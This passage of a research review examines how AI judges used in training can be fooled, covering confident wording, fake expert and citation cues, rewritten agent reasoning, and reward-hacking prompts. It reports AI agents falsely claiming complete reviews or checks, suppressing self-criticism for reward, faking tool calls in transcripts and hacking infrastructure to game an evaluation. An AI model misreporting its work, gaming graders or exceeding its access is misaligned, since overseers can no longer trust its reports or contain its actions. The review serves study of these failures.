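To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the submission and the reference answer. The 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance of empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, which covers general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also have caused acceptances there. The idea also does not easily explain why, with the question present, the same judge accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of problems from AIME,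 a much harder competition. It is unlikely to have solved that many unaided, though the reference answer in its prompt may have guided its solution.

Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict had mixed results. The next table shows the average share of near-empty answers that two Qwen2.5 judges accepted when they gave a verdict directly, and when the majority verdict was taken from five rounds of step-by-step reasoning.

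| Test set | 72B, direct | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

Reasoning helped the larger judge on general questions and made the smaller one worse on every set, especially on easy arithmetic. That pattern would fit judges solving the problem themselves, which a prompt to think step by step encourages. Two Llama 3 judges mostly improved, but the larger of the two got worse on GSM8K. Because the reasoning prompt and the majority vote were always used together, the experiment cannot show which of them caused a change. In the code experiment, every judge wrote an explanation before its verdict, and all six still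 shifted towards "correct".

### Confident and hesitant wording

A judge that rewards a confident tone, as in "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", may well reward "this answer is correct" too, although a confident tone is not itself self-advocacy. Work on the subject goes back at least to 2024, when Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied how judges treat expressions of uncertainty. Moon and colleagues list sensitivity to such expressions among the known weaknesses of language-model judges.

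Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested how confidence affects judges from 2025 and earlier. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then checked the pairs, and they kept the 351 in which it still preferred the better answer. They measured the share of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting.

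The share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It was higher for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 35.3%, and for Prometheus 7B, which its developers had trained specifically to judge, at 68.4%. Reward models that output only a number also varied. Two of them ranked the original pairs with similar accuracy, 84.1% and 86.0%, but confident wording reversed 20.7% of the first model's accurate choices and 6.3% of the second's.

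Since both answers in a pair changed, the figures combine a reward for confidence with a penalty for doubt. The difference matters in training because a judge that penalises doubt trains a policy to drop honest warnings, even if the policy never learns to praise its own answers.

The measure also counts only changes from right to wrong, although some verdicts change in either direction for no good reason. Across all twelve kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 of 4,504 choices, or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of about 22 percentage points. A figure of 5% or 10% may therefore be largely noise for the stronger judges, but most of the effect is real for the weaker ones.

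### Judges released in 2026

Measurements of assertion bias in older judges may not hold for newer ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can change when the answers stay the same and only the judge is different. A developer who replaces a judge therefore needs to measure the new judge's assertion bias.

Some recent evidence suggests that models that judge code still respond to comments. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models and found all of them sensitive to misleading comments, variable names and the order in which two answers appeared. However, misleading comments include more than statements that the code is correct, and some of the models were older ones, such as Qwen3-8B.

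Other evidence suggests that the latest judges are better at finding bugs, which would give them less reason to defer to such comments. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave short Python and Java programs to six models that were current in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the models returned only a verdict, they accepted about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, after corrections to faulty labels. GPT-4o had accepted 41.6% of the wrong C++ programs even without the "correct code" comment. However, the two sets of programs differ, and a known bug in a short function may be much easier to find than the flaw in a failed contest entry.

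Farrag did not add assertions to the programs, but he cites a 2026 study by Zhan and others in which telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts. That claim is stronger than "correct code", and the result is encouraging, though it covers only two judges. It also comes from code, where a careful reader can often find a decisive error. Advice about a sore neck seldom contains one, so a judge's resistance to assertions in code review may not extend to the open-ended answers for which developers most need judges.

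## Appeals to experts and citations

A policy can make its advice about a sore neck look more credible by naming a doctor or a guideline. Authority bias is a judge's tendency to grade an answer higher because it names an expert or a source. The definition in *BiasScope* (2026) also covers stock phrases such as "studies show". The cue can take three forms:

- **An expert.** "A physiotherapist has checked this advice" mentions a kind of person but nobody whom a reader could ask.
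- **An invented citation.** The answer refers to a paper or guideline that does not exist.
- **A real citation that does not support the claim.** The paper exists, but it is about neck surgery, and the answer cites it for a stretching exercise.

A reader can check a citation by finding the source and seeing whether it supports the claim, whereas the bare statement "this is correct" gives the reader nothing to look up. A citation is therefore more like the label on Grossman's box of apples, which is informative because buyers can count the apples.

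A judge without search cannot find or read a cited source. It may recognise a famous paper from its training data, and it can detect a citation numbered 7 when the list has only six references. But it has little way to distinguish a correctly formatted invented reference from an obscure real one, and recognising a title does not show whether the paper supports the claim.

### Expert authors and expert approval

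Besides the "correct code" comment, Moon and colleagues wrote ten comments attributing a program to an expert and ten attributing it to a beginner. They put one of these, chosen at random, at the top of each program. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs each judge accepted, averaged over the five programming languages.

| Judge | Expert, right programs | Expert, wrong programs | Beginner, right programs | Beginner, wrong programs |
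|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.3 | +2.1 | −5.2 | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.6 | +0.9 | −14.3 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 | −0.2 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.0 | +0.1 | −4.1 | −4.0 |

The expert comments barely changed the verdicts, and two judges accepted slightly fewer programs with them. This is surprising because the comments also promised correctness. One reads, "A recognized authority wrote this, guaranteeing the correctness of the approach." The two-word comment "correct code" had a much larger effect. Judges may discount elaborate claims as self-promotion, or they may take the shorter comment for a label someone added after testing the program. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

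The beginner comments lowered acceptance for every judge, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 70B. These comments also warned about the code itself, as in "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors," so the drop reflects both the author's low status and an explicit warning. With most of these judges, a policy would gain more reward by leaving out admissions of doubt than by adding an expert's name.

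An expert label may influence a judge more when it comes from outside the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and added a line after each answer stating its supposed source. The judges tended to prefer answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as simply human, and answers labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's. The label was part of the judge's prompt, so the judge had more reason to trust it than a comment inside the answer. A policy can't normally write such a label, though it can imitate one.

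### Persuasion aimed at the judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, compared an appeal to an expert with six other persuasion techniques. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics test sets and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Human reviewers checked the solutions. Fourteen judge models then graded each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

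The expert version read, "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly." Another version contained the claim that about 93% of people agreed with the solution, and a third contained the claim that the method matched reasoning the judge had supported in past assessments. The table shows the average change in score across the six test sets for the four judges with detailed results.

| Judge | Expert approval | Popular agreement | Judge's past assessments |
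|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.6% | +0.6% | +4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +1.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.9% | −0.4% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4o | −1.0% | −4.5% | +1.7% |

Citing expert approval raised the score in 18 of the 24 combinations of judge and test set. The paper gives an average rise of 2.49%, but this covers only the combinations in which the score rose. Over all 24, the average is about 1.5%, or roughly a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale. GPT-4o gave lower scores on five of the six test sets when answers cited expert approval, and on all six when they claimed that most people agreed.

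With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, combining expert approval with the reference to past assessments raised scores by about 7%, roughly twice the sum of their separate effects. Hwang and colleagues compared the altered solutions with the originals, not with solutions containing neutral sentences of the same length, so some of the rise may have come from the extra text.

The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, in both orders. Adding expert approval to one solution in each pair raised its win rate from 36% to 41%. The other solution's win rate fell by only one point, so most of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. In training, grading one of two otherwise equal answers higher is enough to give it a higher advantage. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some of the techniques but not others.

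### Invented references

Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), an early test of fake references, compared human judges with language models. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the comparison revealed vulnerabilities to authority cues and attractive formatting, as well as failures to notice misinformation.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested fake references on six language-model judges of that year. They used 150 pairs of answers from preference data, with one answer in each pair already marked as better, and a language model invented a source for one of the two. In their example, an answer supports the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 by citing page 143 of a made-up book on comparing decimals.

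The researchers counted how often a judge's choice stayed the same after they changed the prompt. They also measured how often the choice changed when the prompt was identical, because the judges' outputs had some randomness.

| Judge | Same choice when repeated without changes | Same choice with the fake reference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
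| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With only 150 pairs, chance could account for the last two differences. The others are larger and harder to attribute to chance, but they show only that the reference affected the judge, not that it helped the answer. A judge that marked the answer down because the reference was fake would also have changed its choice. In their case studies, however, Ye and colleagues found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. Web addresses affected the judges less than invented books or quotations.

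### Real references that a judge can't open

Research assistants built on language models often give answers with many real references. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons of such answers from the SciArena collection. Researchers who could open the sources had chosen the better answer in each pair. Four judge models then chose between the same answers without access to the sources.

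Hou and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influence of citations from that of length and content. When an answer drew on a wider range of sources than its rival, by one standard deviation, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it and the judge models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. When an answer had more citations, people were 3.5 points less likely to choose it, and Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, was 12.8 points less likely. The number of citations had no clear effect with two of the other models. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding a source would change a verdict.

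To test causes more directly, the researchers altered only the reference list of one answer in each of 169 pairs from a second collection, ResearchQA. Replacing publication years with future ones or wrong past ones, or shuffling the words in titles, lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so the reference lists did affect their choices. With every judge, wrong past years lowered that preference more than future years did, although only a future year is obviously impossible. A preference for recent work could explain this. Most of the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested preferred answers labelled as written in 2025 to those labelled 1950, but Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for newer citations in SciArena.

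Their last alteration comes closest to a real citation that does not support its claim. They shuffled the web addresses within the list, so that each title linked to the wrong paper. Clicking any link would have revealed the error, but the judges' preference fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. Training a policy with such judges would reward a tidy, varied reference list much more than correct links.

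Some ResearchQA answers had a numbered citation in the text with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry with no matching citation. Although these mismatches were visible on the page, the judge models showed no penalty comparable to that shown by people, who were about 10 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in mismatches.

### Models answering prompts with citations

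The largest experiment on fake citations tested models on answering prompts, not grading answers, so its results apply to judges only by analogy. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded to the prompts, and a separate grading model, which had been told whether each claim was true, marked the responses that contained falsehoods.

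Fabricated citations increased errors most when the claim was true. The error rate on true claims rose in every model, by between 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure under authority pressure, but a model that simply deferred to the citation would have accepted the true claim.

A fabricated citation reduced the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points. These three models therefore seem to have become more likely to reject a claim, whether it was true or false. If they graded answers in the same way, an invented citation would lower the grade. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini instead made more errors on both kinds of claim, which looks more like confusion than a consistent shift toward accepting or rejecting claims.

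Whether a fabricated citation named a leading journal or an obscure one made almost no difference, with error rates varying by less than 4 points in every model. The citation's wording mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year was the least harmful in six.

### Why the results differ

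GPT-4o was a judge in several of these experiments, and its results varied. A fake reference changed its choice in 14 more pairs per hundred than repetition alone did. Expert comments on programs moved its acceptance rate by only one or two points, and expert approval of faulty mathematics slightly lowered its scores. The researchers may have used somewhat different versions of GPT-4o, but a general improvement in judges over time can't fully explain these differences.

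Some of the difference comes from how the changes were measured. Ye and colleagues counted changes in either direction, while the other two figures are net changes, in which rises and falls cancel out. The cues also differed. A reference with an author, a year and a page number looks more like evidence than the words "a mathematics expert". No experiment here gave the same judge the same answers with an expert's name on one copy and a fake reference on another, so the effect of the cue's strength is unknown.

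The effect probably also depends on what is being judged. A judge can look for a decisive error in a program or a calculation, but two answers from preference data may be almost equally good. Ye and colleagues found that biases in general had larger effects on preference data than on factual questions, and suggested that biases had more influence when answers differed little in quality. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the reverse for authority cues. When the researchers attached authority statements to wrong answers, judges that reason at length stayed fairly accurate on preference data but were misled more often on factual questions. On a chemistry question, the model DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly, then reversed its judgment because of cited misinformation.

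The two findings are compatible if a judge relies on an outside authority mainly when it can't decide from the answer itself. That may happen because the answers are close in quality or because the question is too hard for the judge. If so, stronger judges would resist authority cues on easy questions but remain vulnerable on hard ones. The results for older models partly fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more susceptible than GPT-4o to expert approval of wrong solutions. But all the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in current judges is uncertain.

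### Whether training produces decorative citations

According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to cite sources since WebGPT, an OpenAI system that learned from people's preferences between cited answers. If the grader doesn't open the sources, a citation that only looks right can earn a policy the same reward as a correct one. Hou and colleagues' results suggest what such training would favour, but their judges graded finished answers, and no policy was trained on the verdicts.

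Bad citations in a trained model's answers would not be enough to show that the judge caused them. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dassen and others in which up to 57% of the citations in some search-based systems came from sources the model looked for after it had written its answer. A model may have learned to do this in earlier training, whether or not a judge rewards it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study (the researchers committed to their plan before collecting results), examines the link between citation cues and the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

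A direct test would train two copies of one policy on the same prompts, with judges that differ only in whether they can open the cited sources. If invented or irrelevant citations became more common only with the judge that could not open the sources, that lack of access would be the likely cause. None of the training runs described in this section makes that comparison.

### Rewards that check the sources

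The nearest evidence comes from a reward that does use the cited pages. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents, which are models that look for information on the web over many steps. The training questions required several linked facts, such as identifying a person in order to find a place connected with that person. Before training, a language model split each question into single statements, about ten on average in one of their test samples. A statement earned credit only if it passed three checks:

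1. The final answer named the people, places or things that the statement was about.
2. The text of the cited pages supported the statement.
3. The statement was linked to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

For the second check, software collected the text the agent had retrieved from each cited address, and the judge read it. An invented address would therefore supply no text, and a real page about something else would not support the statement.

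The share of statements that passed all three checks became the citation score. The total reward was:

reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × (citation score ÷ best citation score in the group)

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A correct answer with half the best citation score in its group would earn 0.85, while a wrong answer would earn nothing, however good its citations. When the researchers also rewarded wrong answers for their citations, the 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

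They compared this method with ordinary GRPO training that rewarded only the correct final answer. The larger, 30-billion-parameter agent scored 24.8% on BrowseComp with the citation reward and 18.9% without it. On a sample of questions that all versions of the agent could solve, the cited pages supported 6.6 of the roughly ten statements per question with the citation reward, 5.3 with ordinary training and 6.2 before either kind of training. Training only for the right answer thus made the sourcing worse, but since that training didn't reward citations, the result doesn't show whether a judge that rewards citations without checking them would encourage fake ones.

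The checks also have gaps. The judge compared each statement with the combined text of all the cited pages, not with the page cited for it, so an irrelevant citation would carry no penalty if another page supplied the evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted no more than 20 addresses per answer to stop agents from earning credit by citing pages in bulk, but an agent could still add a few irrelevant citations below that limit.

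In a version without the third check, agents also learned to exploit well-supported statements by naming people or things that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. The smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The citations in such an answer could be real and accurate without supporting its conclusion.

Human reviewers agreed with 95.1% of the judge's rulings on whether the cited pages supported a statement. They reviewed 164 rulings on ten answers, all from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the figure does not measure how accurate the judge remained once an agent had been trained to satisfy it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compares possible judges for this task and scores relevance separately from factual support. However, its reference labels come from a panel of six language models, which may make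 some of the same mistakes.

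## Checks that were never run

A judge could in principle open a cited source, but the sentence "I ran the tests and they all pass" refers to an event in the policy's own work, which leaves no trace unless software recorded it. Four situations can produce such a claim, and a judge would need different evidence for each.

| What the policy did | Example | What a judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the check and shows it | The answer prints the test code and its output | The ability to run the check again |
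| Ran the check but reports only the result | The tests ran during the work, and the answer says they passed | The transcript or the tool log |
| Could have run the check but didn't | The policy had a code runner and never started it | A complete transcript, so that a missing call proves something |
| Had no means of running the check | The policy could only write text, and it describes running code | A list of the policy's tools |

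A report of a check counts as claimed verification if the policy skipped the check or had no means of running it. Developers test for cases where the model lacked the means. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview, describes a test for "input hallucinations", in which a model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing files. A judge could settle such a case with a list of the model's tools, but a judge prompt that contains only the conversation and a rubric doesn't include one.

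A judge that reads only the final answer can't tell whether the policy ran a check it claims to have run, so running the check increases the reward only if it leads the policy to fix an error the judge would have caught. As an invented example, suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, checking would fix errors in one answer in five, and the judge would have caught half of those errors. Running the check then raises the average reward by 0.1. If the judge would have caught none of them, running the check adds nothing, but claiming to have run it still earns whatever credit the judge gives for the claim.

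### Reports of work that did not happen

Examples go back to at least 2024. According to The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its hidden reasoning that it could not open web addresses, but it did not tell the user. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code that it could not run. Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour when they asked o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written. They argue that a reasoning model's chain of thought often shows intentional deception in such cases, while for models that don't reason first it can be unclear whether the cause is deception, hallucination or sycophancy.

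Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents claim work they did not do. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files. In the prompts, the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and did not pressure them to lie.

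The researchers then searched the tool logs for lines that appear in only one file. They counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one of its unique lines. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what some of the models reported in those runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
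|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of these models, but it still left the user with a wrong impression in about three quarters of its incomplete runs. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose a gap in their work.

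Each task also contained planted defects, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. In this sample, a reward based only on defects found would therefore have favoured the false reports over those that admitted a gap.

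A model can open a file without checking it. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof and said that it had checked it line by line and that every step was justified. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. In its reports from these runs, the model restated that step in its correct textbook form, so the reports did not show the error.

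In an experiment with six of the models, instructions to delegate work to subagents raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97% and reduced the share of runs with explicit false claims from 34.5% to 16.3%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. A main agent may be passing on a subagent's false report, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay such claims without verifying them.

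These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Developers have since released newer models.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead compares an agent's claims with a reconstruction of what happened. Across five models, confirmed false completion claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus to 55 for Claude Sonnet. A false claim counts as "hard" if the agent reported verified work despite a concrete defect, such as a missing output, and "soft" if the agent overstated its results without such a defect. About half of Sonnet's false claims were soft, while those of the other four models were mostly hard. Some false claims accompanied work that passed in full, so passing work does not show that the agent's report is true.

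### What developers measure

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The news site Forkast describes an example from that card in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model had not done the work.

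One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the transcript of a finished coding session and asks for a summary. The transcript contains failures a user could easily miss, such as tests that did not pass. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. The two figures are compatible because the tasks differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the transcript, and the model only has to report them. In a file review, the model has to keep track of what it has not read, then either report the gap or go back and do more work. Training that improves summaries of a given transcript may not improve a model's accounts of its own long tasks. Honesty also does not improve evenly from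 one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

### Self-criticism that only approves

Some prompts ask the policy to criticise its own answer. The policy can write approval instead, which looks like the result of a check. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a word puzzle in which this earns reward. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B had to connect two words, such as CLEAN and INVEST, through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase, like "fast food". It then had to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

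The judge, GPT-5-mini, read the whole response and ruled on each link. A valid chain of two words earned a reward of 1, and each extra word lowered it by 0.1. Any invalid link reduced the reward to 0, so an honest criticism in the response could lead the judge to reject a link and leave the policy with no reward.

Biddulph and Carroll used two methods to raise the reward, ordinary reinforcement learning and prompt optimization. In prompt optimization, a stronger model repeatedly rewrites a weaker model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. The weaker model's weights stay the same, and people can read the resulting instructions to see what the reward encouraged.

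The highest-scoring instructions supplied a template for the critique. The model had to write "Valid." under each link and call the phrase common, then declare the chain optimal at the end. It was not allowed to express doubt about its own answer. With these instructions, 92% of responses contained no unqualified self-criticism.

The judge gave these responses an average reward of 0.63, but their average gold score was 0.24. The gold score is the average of two parts: the same judge's score for the chain after software has removed all commentary, and a mark of 1 if the response contains genuine self-criticism or 0 if it doesn't. Since 8% of responses contained genuine self-criticism, the chains without commentary must have scored about 0.40 on average (2 × 0.24 − 0.08). The commentary therefore raised the reward by about 0.23. Some of that increase may have come from the usage examples beside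 each "Valid.", which could have made weak phrases look more familiar.

This was an extreme result, obtained when the stronger model was told to look for reward hacks and saw responses from a copy of the first model already trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning. Averaged across a set of optimization runs, 47% of responses lacked genuine self-criticism. Removing the prompt instructions that suppressed self-criticism lowered the figure to 25% and raised the gold score from 0.39 to 0.49. When the stronger model was not told to look for hacks, only one run produced prompts that suppressed self-criticism more than 60% of the time.

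Reinforcement learning also produced models that usually left out the criticism, but a monitor found this strategy in only about 1% of their written reasoning, compared with 93% when optimized prompts had similar effects. An auditor who reads a trained model's reasoning may therefore find no decision to withhold criticism, even if the model routinely does so.

### Judges that can see what the agent did

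A judge with access to the transcript can still miss an invented check, because the transcript usually includes the agent's own commentary, and the judge may give that commentary more weight than the record of actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with 800 records of agents using websites. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before each action. A language model rewrote only the reasoning, and nine judge models then assessed whether the agent had succeeded.

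In one example, the task was to book a stay from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Its reasoning was then rewritten to say that the agent had selected March 30 and the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged the original record a failure but judged the rewritten one a success, although it still included the wrong click.

Invented progress of this kind misled judges the most. It raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 points, nearly doubling it, and reversed 42% of the model's failure verdicts. A more confident style without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Judges with better visual reasoning, such as o4-mini, were misled less. Poor reading of screenshots was only part of the problem, since GPT-4o's false-positive rate still rose by 17.5 points when the model received written descriptions of the screenshots instead.

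The researchers also ran two live agents on 50 tasks. They instructed one to report problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 23 points.

Removing the reasoning from the record would prevent this, but it also lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by up to 13.6 points. An honest account helps a judge interpret a series of clicks. The experiment shows that judges credited misleading accounts, but a model wrote those accounts on request, so it doesn't show that agents produce them unprompted. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier.

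A judge that checks claims against the record of actions can still be misled if a tool's output in that record is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), research assistants received search results in two wordings, only one of which included a disclosure. In all but one group of cases, the assistants overclaimed much more when the disclosure was missing. Verifier models that saw the same incomplete text generally accepted the false claims, but in most cases they reversed their verdicts after reading the full version.

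Agents may also tamper with their own logs, so a log is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.

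### Whether judges taught models to do this

The evidence so far shows that current models report work they did not do, and that judges have accepted such reports. The best direct evidence that training with judges caused this behaviour comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could inspect its own training, which outside researchers cannot do, but this is one developer's explanation of one model.

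OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The training may have worked for impossible tasks without affecting tedious ones, where the model can do the work but stops early. Mistaken graders may also not have been the whole cause.

Smyth and colleagues offer an alternative in which no grader makes a mistake. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, every "I reviewed all the files" is true, and training never rewards the claim without the work. The difference between the two appears only after release, when a task is long enough that finishing it takes a lot of effort. The remedy would be harder training tasks, because even a judge with full access to the logs would have found no false claims to penalise during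 training.

A related explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on the report. In many coding tasks, unit tests determine the reward, and nothing grades the closing message. When the code passes, training reinforces a false "I also checked the edge cases" along with the code. This doesn't favour false claims over true ones, but it doesn't discourage them either, so it could preserve a habit the model already had.

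Such a habit could come from human writing. Programmers often end a description of their work by saying that the tests pass, and a model that has learned this pattern may say so whether or not any tests ran. The faulty-proof trial fits this explanation, since the reports described the proof and review one would normally expect. An early version of the word puzzle fits it too. Before Biddulph and Carroll had optimized anything, Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely criticised its own answers, whatever its instructions said. But that model had already been through its developer's own training, so its habits did not come purely from human writing.

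Lost context is a weaker explanation for the file reviews. An agent might forget which files it had skipped if the material exceeded its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Smyth and colleagues found that, for the eight proprietary models, the largest collection filled 76% of the smallest window and the other four filled 27% or less. These figures exclude the agent's own reasoning and repeated searches, so some forgetting remains possible. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, which forgetting a few files cannot explain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a single session in which Fable 5, with no sign of degraded context, invented what a script did and reported it in the same tone as its accurate figures.

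Safety training is another possible cause. Halstead and Westover suggest that the deception they saw in o3-mini might result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies. They propose experiments to test this against other hypotheses.

These explanations can all be partly right. Tests on released models can't determine how much each contributes, because the models differ in far more than how their developers graded them. The word puzzle comes closer to showing this, since its reward is known and the commentary demonstrably raised it. But even there, the judge read a critique that the user had requested, and the model already tended to leave out criticism.

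## Training runs in which models learned to vouch for their own answers

In Biddulph and Carroll's word puzzle, the prompt asked the policy to criticise its own answer, but the policy learned to write approval instead. In other training runs, policies have praised their own answers without being asked. Measuring how often this praise appears as training continues, and how far the score falls when the judge stops giving credit for it, can help show whether the judge encouraged it. Wang, Shi and colleagues made both measurements in 2026. Reports from 2025 give examples or a single measurement of the finished models.

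### Reports from 2025

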